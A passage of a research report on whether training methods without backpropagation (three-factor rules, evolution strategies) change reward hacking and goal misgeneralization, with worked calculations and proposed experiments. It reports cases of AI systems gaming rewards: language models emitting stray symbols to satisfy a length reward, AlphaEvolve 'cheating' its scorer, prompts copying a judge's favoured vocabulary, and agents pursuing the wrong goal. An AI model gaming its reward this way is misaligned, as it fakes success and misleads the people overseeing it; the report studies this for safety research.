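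where a is 1 if the neuron fired and 0 if it didn't. The neuron's own effect on the reward always contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the signal it should learn from. The other neurons' effects average zero but vary from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(N − 1).

With 101 neurons, this noise is 10 times as large as the signal, and averaging it down to half the signal takes about 400 trials. With 10,001 neurons, it is 100 times as large and takes about 40,000 trials. A critic can't remove this noise because it predicts reward from the situation, which doesn't include the other neurons' random spikes. Backpropagation avoids the problem by computing each neuron's effect separately.

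*Noise-based reward-modulated learning* derives a similar result for perturbation. A single random perturbation of n quantities gives the slope in only one direction, so on average the update recovers 1/n of the gradient and the rest is noise.

The Acrobot network has 6 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, so it has 67 noisy neurons and 576 weights. Perturbing all the neurons at once recovers on average 1/67 of the gradient with respect to their summed inputs, while perturbing all the weights recovers 1/576 of the gradient with respect to the weights. This is why *Noise-based reward-modulated learning* adds noise to neurons. Long delays still make the gradient estimate worse, because the trace collects the noise from every step until the reward arrives.

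In 2005 Justin Werfel, Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung derived the slowdown factors already given for node and weight perturbation in simple linear networks. For a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs, the same size as the Pong network, the factor is 32 for node perturbation and 1,024 for weight perturbation. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the factors are 1,000 and a million. These factors help explain why successful networks of this kind tend to be small, although long tasks and correlated inputs can change them.

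This noise affects useful behaviour and exploits alike, so it doesn't specifically protect against reward hacking, but it does affect which an agent learns first. The number of trials needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. If one neuron's spike triggers a useful action worth 1 and another's triggers an exploit worth 0.2, the agent needs 25 times as many trials to learn the exploit. If the exploit is worth 5 instead, the agent learns it first, and the useful action takes 25 times as many trials. A large broadcast network that trains for a limited time would therefore tend to learn large, frequent payoffs and miss subtle ones, regardless of which the designer intended.

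### Rewards built by hand

Researchers often adjust the reward to keep a noisy learner stable, and the adjustment can change which behaviour the agent learns. For Cartpole and Acrobot, *Noise-based reward-modulated learning* divides the prediction error by the current reward, so the broadcast signal becomes

(reward − expected reward) / reward

Suppose the expected score is 100. A score of 200 then gives a signal of 0.5, and a score of 50 gives −1. A behaviour that scores 50 and 200 equally often averages 125, but its average signal is −0.25. The agent therefore learns to prefer a behaviour that always scores 100, even though its average score is lower.

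The same division limits the effect of a very large score. With an expected score of 100, an exploit that scores a million gives a signal of 0.9999, only about twice the signal for a score of 200. The agent could still learn the exploit, but finding it once would change the weights much less than under the raw score. An agent trained with backpropagation on the same scaled signal would have the same incentives, so any protection would come from the scaling, not the local rule.

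The rule matters more in *Bio-Inspired Autonomous Learning Algorithm With Application to Mobile Robot Obstacle Avoidance* (2022), for which Liu, Hua and colleagues built a small wheeled robot with two distance sensors and a controller of ten spiking neurons on a programmable chip. When an obstacle is close on one side, a simulated dopamine neuron releases reward, which strengthens a connection that makes the robot turn away. The reward stops once the obstacle is no longer close.

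On its first attempt, the robot hit the obstacle because the connection took 1.17 seconds to reach its maximum strength. On the second and third attempts, the connection took 0.64 and 0.23 seconds, and the robot turned in time. In a later test, it avoided four obstacles in a row and stopped in front of a fifth that blocked both sides. A separate circuit that the designers had wired in advance made it stop. The experiment had no backpropagation agent for comparison.

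The robot learned to get away from obstacles faster, even though dopamine was released only near them, because the designers' wiring determined which connection the dopamine strengthened. A policy gradient learner that treated the same dopamine signal as its reward would have an incentive to stay beside an obstacle. The study didn't test this, but the design shows that a signal can work well as a third factor and still be badly misspecified as a quantity to maximize.

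The learning rule could also make the robot keep turning after it had passed the obstacle, if the strengthened connection kept its new weight. Liu and colleagues note this problem in an earlier robot. To prevent it, they made the weight decay back to its starting value and stored the lasting memory in the learning rate, which grows each time the robot meets an obstacle. The unwanted turning would happen after the reward had stopped, so this failure comes from how the rule stores what the robot has learned.

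### A robot that went in circles

The clearest unintended behaviour appears in *SpikeAEC* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a simulated robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The robot's controller includes an actor that proposes familiar actions, an explorer that proposes alternatives and a critic that computes a temporal-difference error. These parts learn by three-factor rules, with simulated dopamine training the actor and acetylcholine training the explorer. The training of the network that processes the camera's signals is not fully local, because it includes a gradient method adapted to spiking neurons.

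The reward is dense and designed by hand. The robot receives a reward for progress toward the target, a reward or penalty for how it handles obstacles, and a final +2 for reaching the target or −2 for a collision. SpikeAEC earned a cumulative reward of 915, compared with 870 for the best of seven other brain-inspired controllers. The comparison does not include a standard agent trained entirely with backpropagation. Replacing all of SpikeAEC's three-factor rules with ordinary STDP, which ignores reward, cut the average reward per goal from 8.5 to 1.7.

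When Liu and colleagues used only the dopamine signal, the simulated robot kept circling instead of settling on a direct route. With acetylcholine followed by dopamine, it went more directly to the target. The circling resembles the boat that went round a lagoon for points, but it could have at least three causes.

- The robot may have been hacking its reward. If moving toward the target earns more than moving away costs, a robot can collect progress rewards by going in circles.
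- The learning rule may have drifted. In the published equations, neither the dopamine signal nor the actor's eligibility trace can be negative, so dopamine can strengthen the connections that promote an action but never weaken them. A robot that happened to circle could then strengthen the habit without earning more reward.
- The robot may not have explored enough to find the direct route.

The study describes only the paths. A record of the measured reward would help distinguish these explanations, as it would for the one-neuron agent. Acetylcholine stopped the circling, but this doesn't settle the question, because a change in the learning rule can also lead an agent away from an exploit that earns high reward.

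### Testing both rules on a faulty reward

None of these studies trained the same agent on a deliberately faulty reward under both a three-factor rule and backpropagation. Lemmel and Grosu came closest by comparing learning methods on the same tasks, but those tasks weren't designed to set measured reward against an intended outcome. The experiments therefore give only indirect evidence on whether the learning rule changes reward hacking.

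These experiments show that local rules can learn a measured reward well enough to control a paddle, a pole or a simulated arm, sometimes as well as backpropagation. We therefore can't assume that a local learner is too weak to find an exploit. The absence of reported hacking is weak evidence that these agents don't hack their rewards. In Pong, no exploit earns more reward than pursuing the intended aim, and in the SpiNNaker experiment, the network can't influence its reward at all. When the published score is calculated from the reward, an agent that hacked it would look successful. Researchers may also correct a reward that produces strange behaviour before they publish, so the published experiments may not be a random sample of what these agents do.

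A small change to the Pong task would allow a direct test. Suppose aiming at column 1 always earned 1.2, wherever the ball was, while all other rewards stayed the same. An agent that always aimed at column 1 would earn 1.2 per round but could catch the ball in only four of the 32 positions, whereas one that always aimed at the ball would earn 1.0 and could catch it in all of them. The experimenter would have to count catches separately, because the reward would no longer indicate them.

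A fair test would give both rules the same network, noise and number of rounds. The agent can easily miss the exploit in this task, because a random aim hits column 1 only once in 32 tries on average, while up to seven columns around the ball earn some reward and lead the agent toward the intended aim. Once the neuron for the ball's column fires most on nearly every round, the agent almost never tries column 1. A rule that settled faster might therefore appear safer only because it had stopped exploring sooner.

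The experimenter should also train both agents on the original reward, to check that each rule can learn the intended task. A further test should train them on a version in which aiming at column 1 always gives a reward of 0.8. If an agent still aimed at column 1 when the ball's column gave a higher reward, the reward could not explain its preference, and drift would be a likely cause. Varying the number of rounds would show whether the slower learner avoids the exploit or reaches it later.

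## Training language models without backpropagation

The networks in those experiments are far smaller than language models, which have billions of weights. Since 2025, several groups have tuned language models with evolution strategies instead of backpropagation. One group compared the two methods on a reward that is easy to hack.

The worked examples in this section are calculations made for this report, not published results.

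### Noise in the weights and one broadcast reward

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, first released in 2025, use an evolution strategy much like the one that played Q\*bert to tune all the weights of a language model. At each step, N copies of the model, each with random noise in all its weights, answer the training questions and earn one reward each. Subtracting the copies' average reward and dividing by the standard deviation turns this reward into a score Zₙ. Each weight in the original model then changes by

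Δw = α × (1/N) × Σₙ Zₙ εₙ

where α is the learning rate and εₙ is the noise that this weight received in copy n, before scaling by the noise size σ. Suppose there are two copies. The copy with the higher reward has Z = 1 and noise of +0.5 on some weight, and the other has Z = −1 and noise of −0.3. The weight changes by α × (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4α, toward the noise that earned more.

This is weight perturbation with a population of copies, and it resembles a three-factor rule. Each weight's update is a local quantity multiplied by a broadcast number that is the same for every weight, and the population's average reward serves as the baseline. The noise stays fixed while a copy generates its whole answer, so the noise acts like an eligibility trace that doesn't decay.

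Unlike three-factor rules, evolution strategies ignore neuron activity, so a weight that had no effect on the answer changes about as much as one that determined it. An animal also can't test 30 altered copies of its brain and then restore the original. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) draws a similar contrast between dopamine-like feedback, which reinforces a single action, and evolution, which evaluates whole patterns of behaviour. Results from evolution strategies are therefore evidence about training without backpropagation, and only indirectly about three-factor rules.

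The method's success is surprising because noise grows quickly with the number of weights, yet Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies per step for models with billions of weights. They suggest that tuning a pretrained model may require changes in relatively few independent directions.

### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, to answer briefly. They used two training questions. One was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", with the target answer "8", and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the target "No". The measured reward was

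R = −|length of the model's answer − length of the target answer|

counted in characters. It didn't depend on whether the answer was correct, so a single stray symbol in reply to the sum earned as much as "8".

One study compared evolution strategies with GRPO, which uses backpropagation and scores each answer against the average of its group. Both methods generated 30 answers per question at each step and ran for 1,000 steps, with four runs per setting. GRPO could also include a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. KL divergence measures this movement. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more.

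GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols when the penalty strength β was 0 or 0.01. Stronger penalties prevented this. Evolution strategies had no penalty and produced none at any of three noise levels. The table gives the results on eight new questions for the settings with an average reward above 0.85. The reward is rescaled so that 1 is a perfect length and 0 is an error of 2,000 characters.

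| Method | Setting | Measured reward | KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| Evolution strategies | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
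| Evolution strategies | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

The averages in the first two rows leave out the runs that hacked the reward. Those runs probably earned more, because the target answers to the new questions have at most five characters, and a model that always replied with one symbol would score at least 0.998. The averages in the table correspond to errors of about 160 to 270 characters. Qiu and colleagues describe the reward under evolution strategies as comparable to GRPO's at β = 0 and 0.01, but they compare it with the GRPO runs that didn't hack.

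The average divergence from the original model is lowest for GRPO without a penalty, even though a penalty should keep the model closer to the original. Leaving out the hacked runs may explain this, since removing them would lower the average if they had moved furthest. With so few runs, the difference could also be chance.

Evolution strategies were clearly more consistent than GRPO. Qiu and colleagues report that the standard deviation in reward was 15.5 times as large for GRPO as for evolution strategies. That figure matches the ratio between the most variable GRPO setting in the table and the least variable evolution strategies setting. The ratio of the average standard deviations is about 9.

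### Must an exploit survive noise?

Qiu and colleagues argue that evolution strategies optimize a distribution of models around the current weights, while GRPO optimizes a single model. They say a solution that hacks the reward is rarely surrounded by other good solutions, so its reward collapses when noise shifts the weights. This smoothing effect can cause weight perturbation to miss an exploit that depends on exact weights.

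Smoothing could also favour the exploit. Suppose that when noise is added, 95 percent of the copies of a model that answers "8" still give a short output, compared with 90 percent for a model that writes a stray symbol. The remaining copies of each write 300 characters too many. The average errors are then 15 and 30 characters, so evolution strategies favour the correct answer. If the percentages were swapped, they would favour the symbol. A model that gives the same symbol to every question might well tolerate noise better than one that has to work out each answer.

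One way to find out would be to add noise to the weights of a hacked GRPO model and an honest one, and compare how fast their rewards fall. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack direct evidence for their broader hypothesis that weight noise smooths the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They derive a link between the accuracy of a learned reward model and the flatness of the solution, meaning how little the reward changes when the weights shift. Steering training toward flat regions kept a language model from hacking the model that judged its mathematics answers. They did this with backpropagation, so even if flatness protects against hacking, a designer can get it without giving up backpropagation.

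Qiu and colleagues also point to where each method adds exploration noise. GRPO picks each token, a word or word fragment, partly at random, which gives it many chances to produce a rewarded symbol. Their evolution strategies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so all the variation comes from the weights. Suppose the original model replies with a single stray symbol once in 1,000 tries. With 30 answers per step, GRPO would sample that reply about 30 times in 1,000 steps even if it never became more likely, and each time the reply would receive a far higher reward than the long answers sampled with it. Under greedy decoding, the symbol appears only if noise in the weights makes it the most likely reply.

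Less random sampling seems to reduce the discovery of exploits, though not by much. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models trained to look for loopholes in regulations found 70 percent of the known ones on average when no defence was used. Making the sampling much less random was the strongest defence during training, but it only lowered that figure to 57 percent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead traces hacking to poor exploration, where capable models settle on a locally rewarding strategy before they discover the safe one. It suggests that standard fixes to exploration and credit assignment may not be enough to prevent this.

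The GRPO settings may matter as much as the method. A penalty of 0.0167 stopped the hacking and gave a reward of 0.911, close to the best result for evolution strategies. GRPO's performance also depends heavily on its setup on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies beat GRPO on all seven models they tested. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution strategies code but a different GRPO setup, and GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks. On Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, evolution strategies scored 16.8 percent in the first study and 15.2 percent in the second, while GRPO scored at most 14.9 percent in the first and 37.6 percent in the second.

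There were also only 12 runs of evolution strategies, four at each of three noise levels, and none showed hacking. If each run had a 22 percent chance of hacking, 12 runs without hacking would still happen about one time in 20.

The task is also an unusual test of reward hacking, because the exploit (a stray symbol) and the correct short answer ("8") earn the same reward. Under both methods, the reward favours shortening long answers, and the experiment shows which kind of short answer each method happens to reach. It doesn't show whether evolution strategies would avoid an exploit that earns more reward than the intended behaviour, as in the boat race. The evolution strategy that found the million-point bug in Q\*bert did exploit it.

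### Drift, forgetting and coverage

Evolution strategies may avoid some exploits but still damage a model in other ways. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

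Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain this movement as a random walk. Most directions in weight space hardly affect the reward, so the noise in those directions doesn't cancel out completely, and the leftovers accumulate. They predict that

squared distance moved ≈ α² × d × T / N

where d is the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of copies. For their model with 4 billion weights, α = 0.00075, N = 30 and T = 100, the formula gives a distance of 87. They measured 87.28, while GRPO had moved the weights by 1.00. After three more tasks of 100 steps each, the formula gives 173, and they measured 173.00. Since the formula contains no reward, nearly all of this movement was unrelated to what the model was learning.

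Unlike the unsupervised bias of R-STDP, the random walk has no preferred direction, so it doesn't push the model toward any particular behaviour, though it can still do harm. Over the four tasks, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 percent under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the model gained 2.2 points under evolution strategies and lost 1.3 under GRPO.

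Hoy and colleagues also measured how much the models' answers changed. After training on Countdown alone, the KL divergence on that task was 0.21 for evolution strategies and 0.38 for GRPO, in line with the low divergence that Qiu and colleagues found. But evolution strategies changed answers on other tasks more than GRPO did. Training on mathematics shifted the answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 under evolution strategies and by 0.01 under GRPO, though the size of this effect varied a lot between runs. A low divergence on the training task therefore does not show that the rest of the model is unchanged.

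The random walk also helps show how much noise an exploit would have to withstand. The noise added to one copy of the model that Hoy and colleagues used has a total length of about 95, which is 95 times the distance that GRPO moved the weights on Countdown. But along any single direction chosen in advance, the noise typically shifts the weights by only 0.0015. An exploit that depends on one direction would barely be affected, while one that depends on a delicate arrangement of millions of weights might stop working.

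Researchers dispute whether the drift necessarily causes forgetting. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO but generally preserved performance on other tasks. When they undid the smallest weight changes, which were the majority by count, accuracy on the training task stayed about the same. They attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples.

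If the model does forget, it loses part of the intended outcome without gaining measured reward, so forgetting isn't reward hacking. Forgetting does weaken Qiu and colleagues' claim that models tuned with their method are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. They reason that evolution strategies lead to less reward hacking, but a model could also lose a guardrail through drift. In their 2026 conference poster, they repeat the claim of less hacking and list the effect of random walks on forgetting as future work.

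Ba and colleagues also found that the two methods spread probability over answers differently. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks.

| Model | Correct on one try | At least one correct in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| after GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| after evolution strategies | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO improved the model's usual answer but made rare correct answers rarer. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) argues for evolution strategies as a way to keep a wide range of solutions. If the rewarded answer were an exploit, GRPO might suppress honest answers more completely than evolution strategies, which might still leave the model giving one occasionally. No one seems to have tested this. Keeping a wide range of solutions could also preserve rare exploits.

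### Other searches without backpropagation

As of December 2026, no published follow-up appears to test for reward hacking when evolution strategies tune a language model's weights. The nearest evidence comes from methods that search over text or code, where reward hacking is common.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and others who worked with it, calls reward hacking a frequent failure. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." A critic program warned users about known loopholes before each search, but new ones kept appearing.

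Prompt optimization improves a model's written instructions without changing its weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran it on tasks with exploitable rewards, and the resulting instructions described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those passages reduced the unwanted behaviour and kept the legitimate improvements. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, although the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

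None of these searches adds noise to weights, so they don't refute the explanation that Qiu and colleagues give.

### How far each method has pushed

An optimizer can also look safe because it hasn't optimized its reward very far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as a language model is optimized further against a faulty reward. They used one large reward model in place of human judgment and treated its score as the intended outcome. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one and used the smaller models' scores as the measured reward. As optimization continued, the measured reward kept rising while the intended outcome rose at first and then fell, an effect they call overoptimization.

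They compared reinforcement learning by PPO with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in intended outcome closely followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the intended outcome peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1, and at d = 4 the entire gain is gone. Someone who tested the method only up to d = 2 would see nothing but improvement.

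*Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that the kind of reward error also matters. If the measured reward is wrong only about the very best answers, performance can look acceptable at a small divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. In the experiment with short answers, an average error of more than 160 characters means most of the improvement was still in shortening long answers. The models tuned with evolution strategies may not have reached the region where a stray symbol competes with a correct short answer, at least on the new questions.

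The change can be sudden. In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt reported that as agents became more capable, some reached a threshold at which their behaviour changed and performance on the intended goal fell sharply. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) examined when hacking begins within a training run. They recorded 325 runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems with an exploitable grader, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

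A model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset earlier. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem all affected when onset occurred, and it varied even between runs with identical settings. Predictions of the median onset in five runs, based on five other runs with the same settings, were off by 24 percent on average. Reordering the problems alone could nearly double the time before onset. All these runs used backpropagation, so one learning method can give very different results depending on its settings. Four runs per setting and a single stopping point are weak evidence for ranking two methods.

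When hacking begins also depends on how well the model can do the intended task. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that switched from hacking to honest solutions and later went back to hacking. When researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, the models went back sooner. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back. A learning rule might therefore lead to less hacking simply because it makes the model better at the intended task.

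### Comparing at equal measured reward

A fair comparison of two learning methods needs a measure of how hard each has optimized. KL divergence is a natural candidate, since step counts aren't comparable when methods learn at different speeds. Qiu and colleagues plot reward against it to argue that evolution strategies find better trade-offs, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also treats it as a limit on optimization pressure. KL divergence works well within one method but can mislead between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. They point out that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour a great deal, while other changes affect neither the proxy nor the true reward. The random walk of evolution strategies produces untargeted changes of this second kind.

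The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the intended outcome against the measured reward. This suggests that it is better to train both agents until they earn the same measured reward, and then compare them on the intended outcome. If one agent does worse, it got more of its measured reward by exploiting the fault.

The intended outcome should be measured separately from the reward, because models with equal rewards can behave very differently. For example, one model might always answer correctly but write 200 characters too many. Another might reply with a single symbol, which counts as the correct length, 90 percent of the time and write 2,000 characters too many the rest of the time. Both have a measured reward of 0.9, but the second model answers at most 10 percent of the questions correctly.

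The study by Qiu and colleagues only partly meets this criterion. The average rewards in the table are similar, but only after the removal of the hacked GRPO runs, which are the runs the comparison is about. Qiu and colleagues measure the intended outcome by KL divergence, which they say correlates strongly with question-answering performance, instead of reporting the share of correct answers. GRPO sometimes hacked the reward and evolution strategies did not. This shows that two methods can behave differently on the same faulty reward, but it doesn't show that evolution strategies hack less at the same level of measured reward.

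Comparing methods at equal measured reward also has a limit. If one of two methods never reaches the reward that the exploit gives, they can be compared only at lower rewards. Wahi distinguishes the behaviours a method could in principle produce from those it finds within its budget, and recommends reporting the measured and intended rewards separately. Experimenters should therefore also report the highest measured reward that each method reached with the same amount of computation. A method that hacks less because it stops early may be useful in practice, but more computation could remove the advantage.

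A stronger version of the experiment would reward the exploit more than the correct answer, for example by favoring a one-character reply even when the answer is "Paris". It would include every run in the averages and count correct answers at each reward level. Running evolution strategies with random sampling instead of greedy decoding would show whether the difference comes from the weight noise or the decoding method. The experimenter could also vary the noise while holding the learning rate fixed. Qiu and colleagues always set the learning rate to half the noise level in this task, so their runs with less noise also took smaller steps. If exploits fail because weight noise disrupts them, hacking should appear as the noise shrinks, even at the same measured reward.

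## Which goal is learned when several fit the reward

In goal misgeneralization, a wrong goal earns as much measured reward as the right one in every training situation, so the reward doesn't determine which one the agent learns. If the learning rule affects an agent's goals, the effect should be easiest to see here.

The worked examples in this section are calculations made for this report, not published results.

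### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with PPO and backpropagation for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. In test levels with the coin in a random place, the agent ran to the wall instead of the coin, but it still picked up the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have by accident.

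When the coin lay in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Reliance on location was harder to remove in a maze where the agent had to reach cheese placed somewhere in an upper-right region. The agent kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large.

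Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which position did not predict the reward. The agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards.

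The CoinRun agent had learned two wrong goals. Its critic had learned to value the end wall. It gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor, which chooses the actions, had learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases. The researchers had trained both by backpropagation on the same levels, and the two shared most of their network, so one learning rule can produce different goals even within one agent.

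The critic's error could matter more in a three-factor agent that keeps learning after training. Suppose the third factor were the temporal-difference error and the coin were in the middle of the level. Approaching the wall would then strengthen recently active synapses. The temporal-difference error would turn negative and begin to correct the critic only after the agent reached the wall and received no reward.

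Later work has mostly changed what the agent sees. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without any reward information there, and came to pursue the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies the choice of training levels. It also scores each agent on the wrong goal, without using that score for training, to check whether an agent with a low reward is competently pursuing that goal or has simply failed. None of these experiments compared backpropagation with a local rule.

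### A calculation with two inputs

A much smaller case shows how a learning rule could affect the choice. Suppose an agent predicts its reward from two inputs. The coin has an input of 1 and the wall an input of 2, because the wall is larger and easier to see. In training they always appear together, and the reward is then 1. The prediction is

w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 2

and any weights that make this equal 1 are perfect in training.

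A single layer can learn by changing each weight in proportion to

(reward − prediction) × input

This is a three-factor rule in which the prediction error is the broadcast signal and the postsynaptic term is constant. If the weights start at zero, every update is a multiple of (1, 2), so learning stops at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. The coin then accounts for 20 percent of the prediction and the wall for 80 percent.

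Now give each input its own hidden neuron, so that its signal passes through two weights in a row. If both weights start at u = 0.01, gradient descent keeps them equal, and together they act like a single weight of u². Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size as well as to its input. By the time the coin's u has grown by a factor g, the wall's has grown by g². Learning stops when

0.0001 × (g² + 2g⁴) = 1

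which gives g = 8.4. The wall now accounts for about 99 percent of the prediction.

The extra layer, not backpropagation, accounts for the move from 80 to 99 percent, because in a single layer the prediction-error rule is already gradient descent. To isolate the effect of the learning rule, we have to keep the two-layer network and change only how its first-layer weights learn. We can do this with feedback alignment. With a single output, both hidden neurons receive the same broadcast error, and each multiplies it by its own fixed factor.

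| Network | How the weights learn | Coin | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| one layer | prediction error, same as gradient descent | 20% | 80% |
| two layers | backpropagation | 1% | 99% |
| two layers | broadcast error, equal fixed responses | 6% | 94% |
| two layers | only the second layer learns | 20% | 80% |

An agent that had to choose between a lone coin and a lone wall would go to the wall in every row. The choice changes only if the coin's neuron responds to the error more than four times as strongly as the wall's. If the responses are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the agent chooses the coin in about 16 percent of networks. Under backpropagation, with random starting weights of about 0.01, it does so in fewer than 1 percent. So although both rules fit the reward perfectly, they differ in how often they learn the intended goal.

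This result doesn't show what would happen in CoinRun. The input strengths were chosen by hand, and swapping them would make the same rules favour the coin. The toy network also receives the coin and the wall as separate inputs, while the CoinRun agent has to learn to recognize both from pixels. The toy network only predicts reward, so nothing it learns affects which inputs it receives next.

Some of the preference for the wall doesn't come from gradients. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) compares gradient descent with guess and check, which draws random weights until it finds some that fit the training data. In the single-layer example with standard normal weights, guess and check also gives the wall 80 percent on average, though about 37 percent of the successful guesses rely more on the coin than on the wall. *Deep lifts* (2026) argues that networks can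 generalize with even the "dumbest" optimizer.

The design of the neurons can matter as much as the learning rule. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on pairs of images, a handwritten digit and a more complex photograph, either of which was enough to determine the answer. A standard network relied mostly on the digits. Changing only the activation function, which sets how a neuron responds to its total input, shifted this reliance toward one image or the other. Methods that all start from exact gradients may differ too, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines how the bias toward simple solutions depends on the optimizer.

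### Why a shortcut comes first

A shortcut is a simple feature that predicts the right answer in training but has nothing to do with what makes it right. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that gradient descent can learn a shortcut first and then hold back the real feature. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The correct answer depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value predicts it alone. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the correct answer in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining values are random.

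They train a network with one hidden layer on a steady supply of new examples. The weights for the shortcut grow exponentially, and the network soon bases its answers entirely on the third value. Most of its answers are then right, so most errors are small and drive little further learning, and the weights for the real feature barely grow. Accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples where the shortcut works and zero where it fails, even after the network has seen enough examples that it would have learned the real feature had there been no shortcut. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarizes related work on "gradient starvation", in which a stronger feature lowers a network's response to a weaker one.

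The proof requires exceptions to be very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer. When exceptions were more common, simulated networks did eventually learn the real feature, though some of their neurons kept using the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for a single idealized neuron. It starts when the shortcut has stopped growing, and gives the time until the real feature catches up:

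time = log(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = log((1 − λ)/λ)

Here w₀ is the starting weight for the real feature, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.01, catching up takes about 13 units of time when 10 percent of examples are exceptions, 59 when 1 percent are, and 404 when 0.1 percent are. CoinRun is a very different task, but a similar dependence on the share of exceptions could help explain why a few levels with moved coins had such a large effect.

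A three-factor rule would probably learn the same shortcut first. With λ = 0.1, the third value has a correlation of 0.8 with the correct answer, so a synapse that receives only this value and a broadcast error can learn the correlation directly. The first two values are each uncorrelated with the answer. To learn from them, the network needs hidden neurons that respond to both together, and broadcast rules are worst at training hidden neurons.

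Which feature a network learns also depends on the amount of data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, counting both the rule the network learns and the errors it leaves. A complex feature takes longer to describe, but with enough data it reduces the errors by more than it lengthens the rule. They therefore predict that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the data grow, and their neural network experiments followed this sequence. A noisy broadcast rule, which gets less information from each trial, might therefore stay with a shortcut for longer than backpropagation would.

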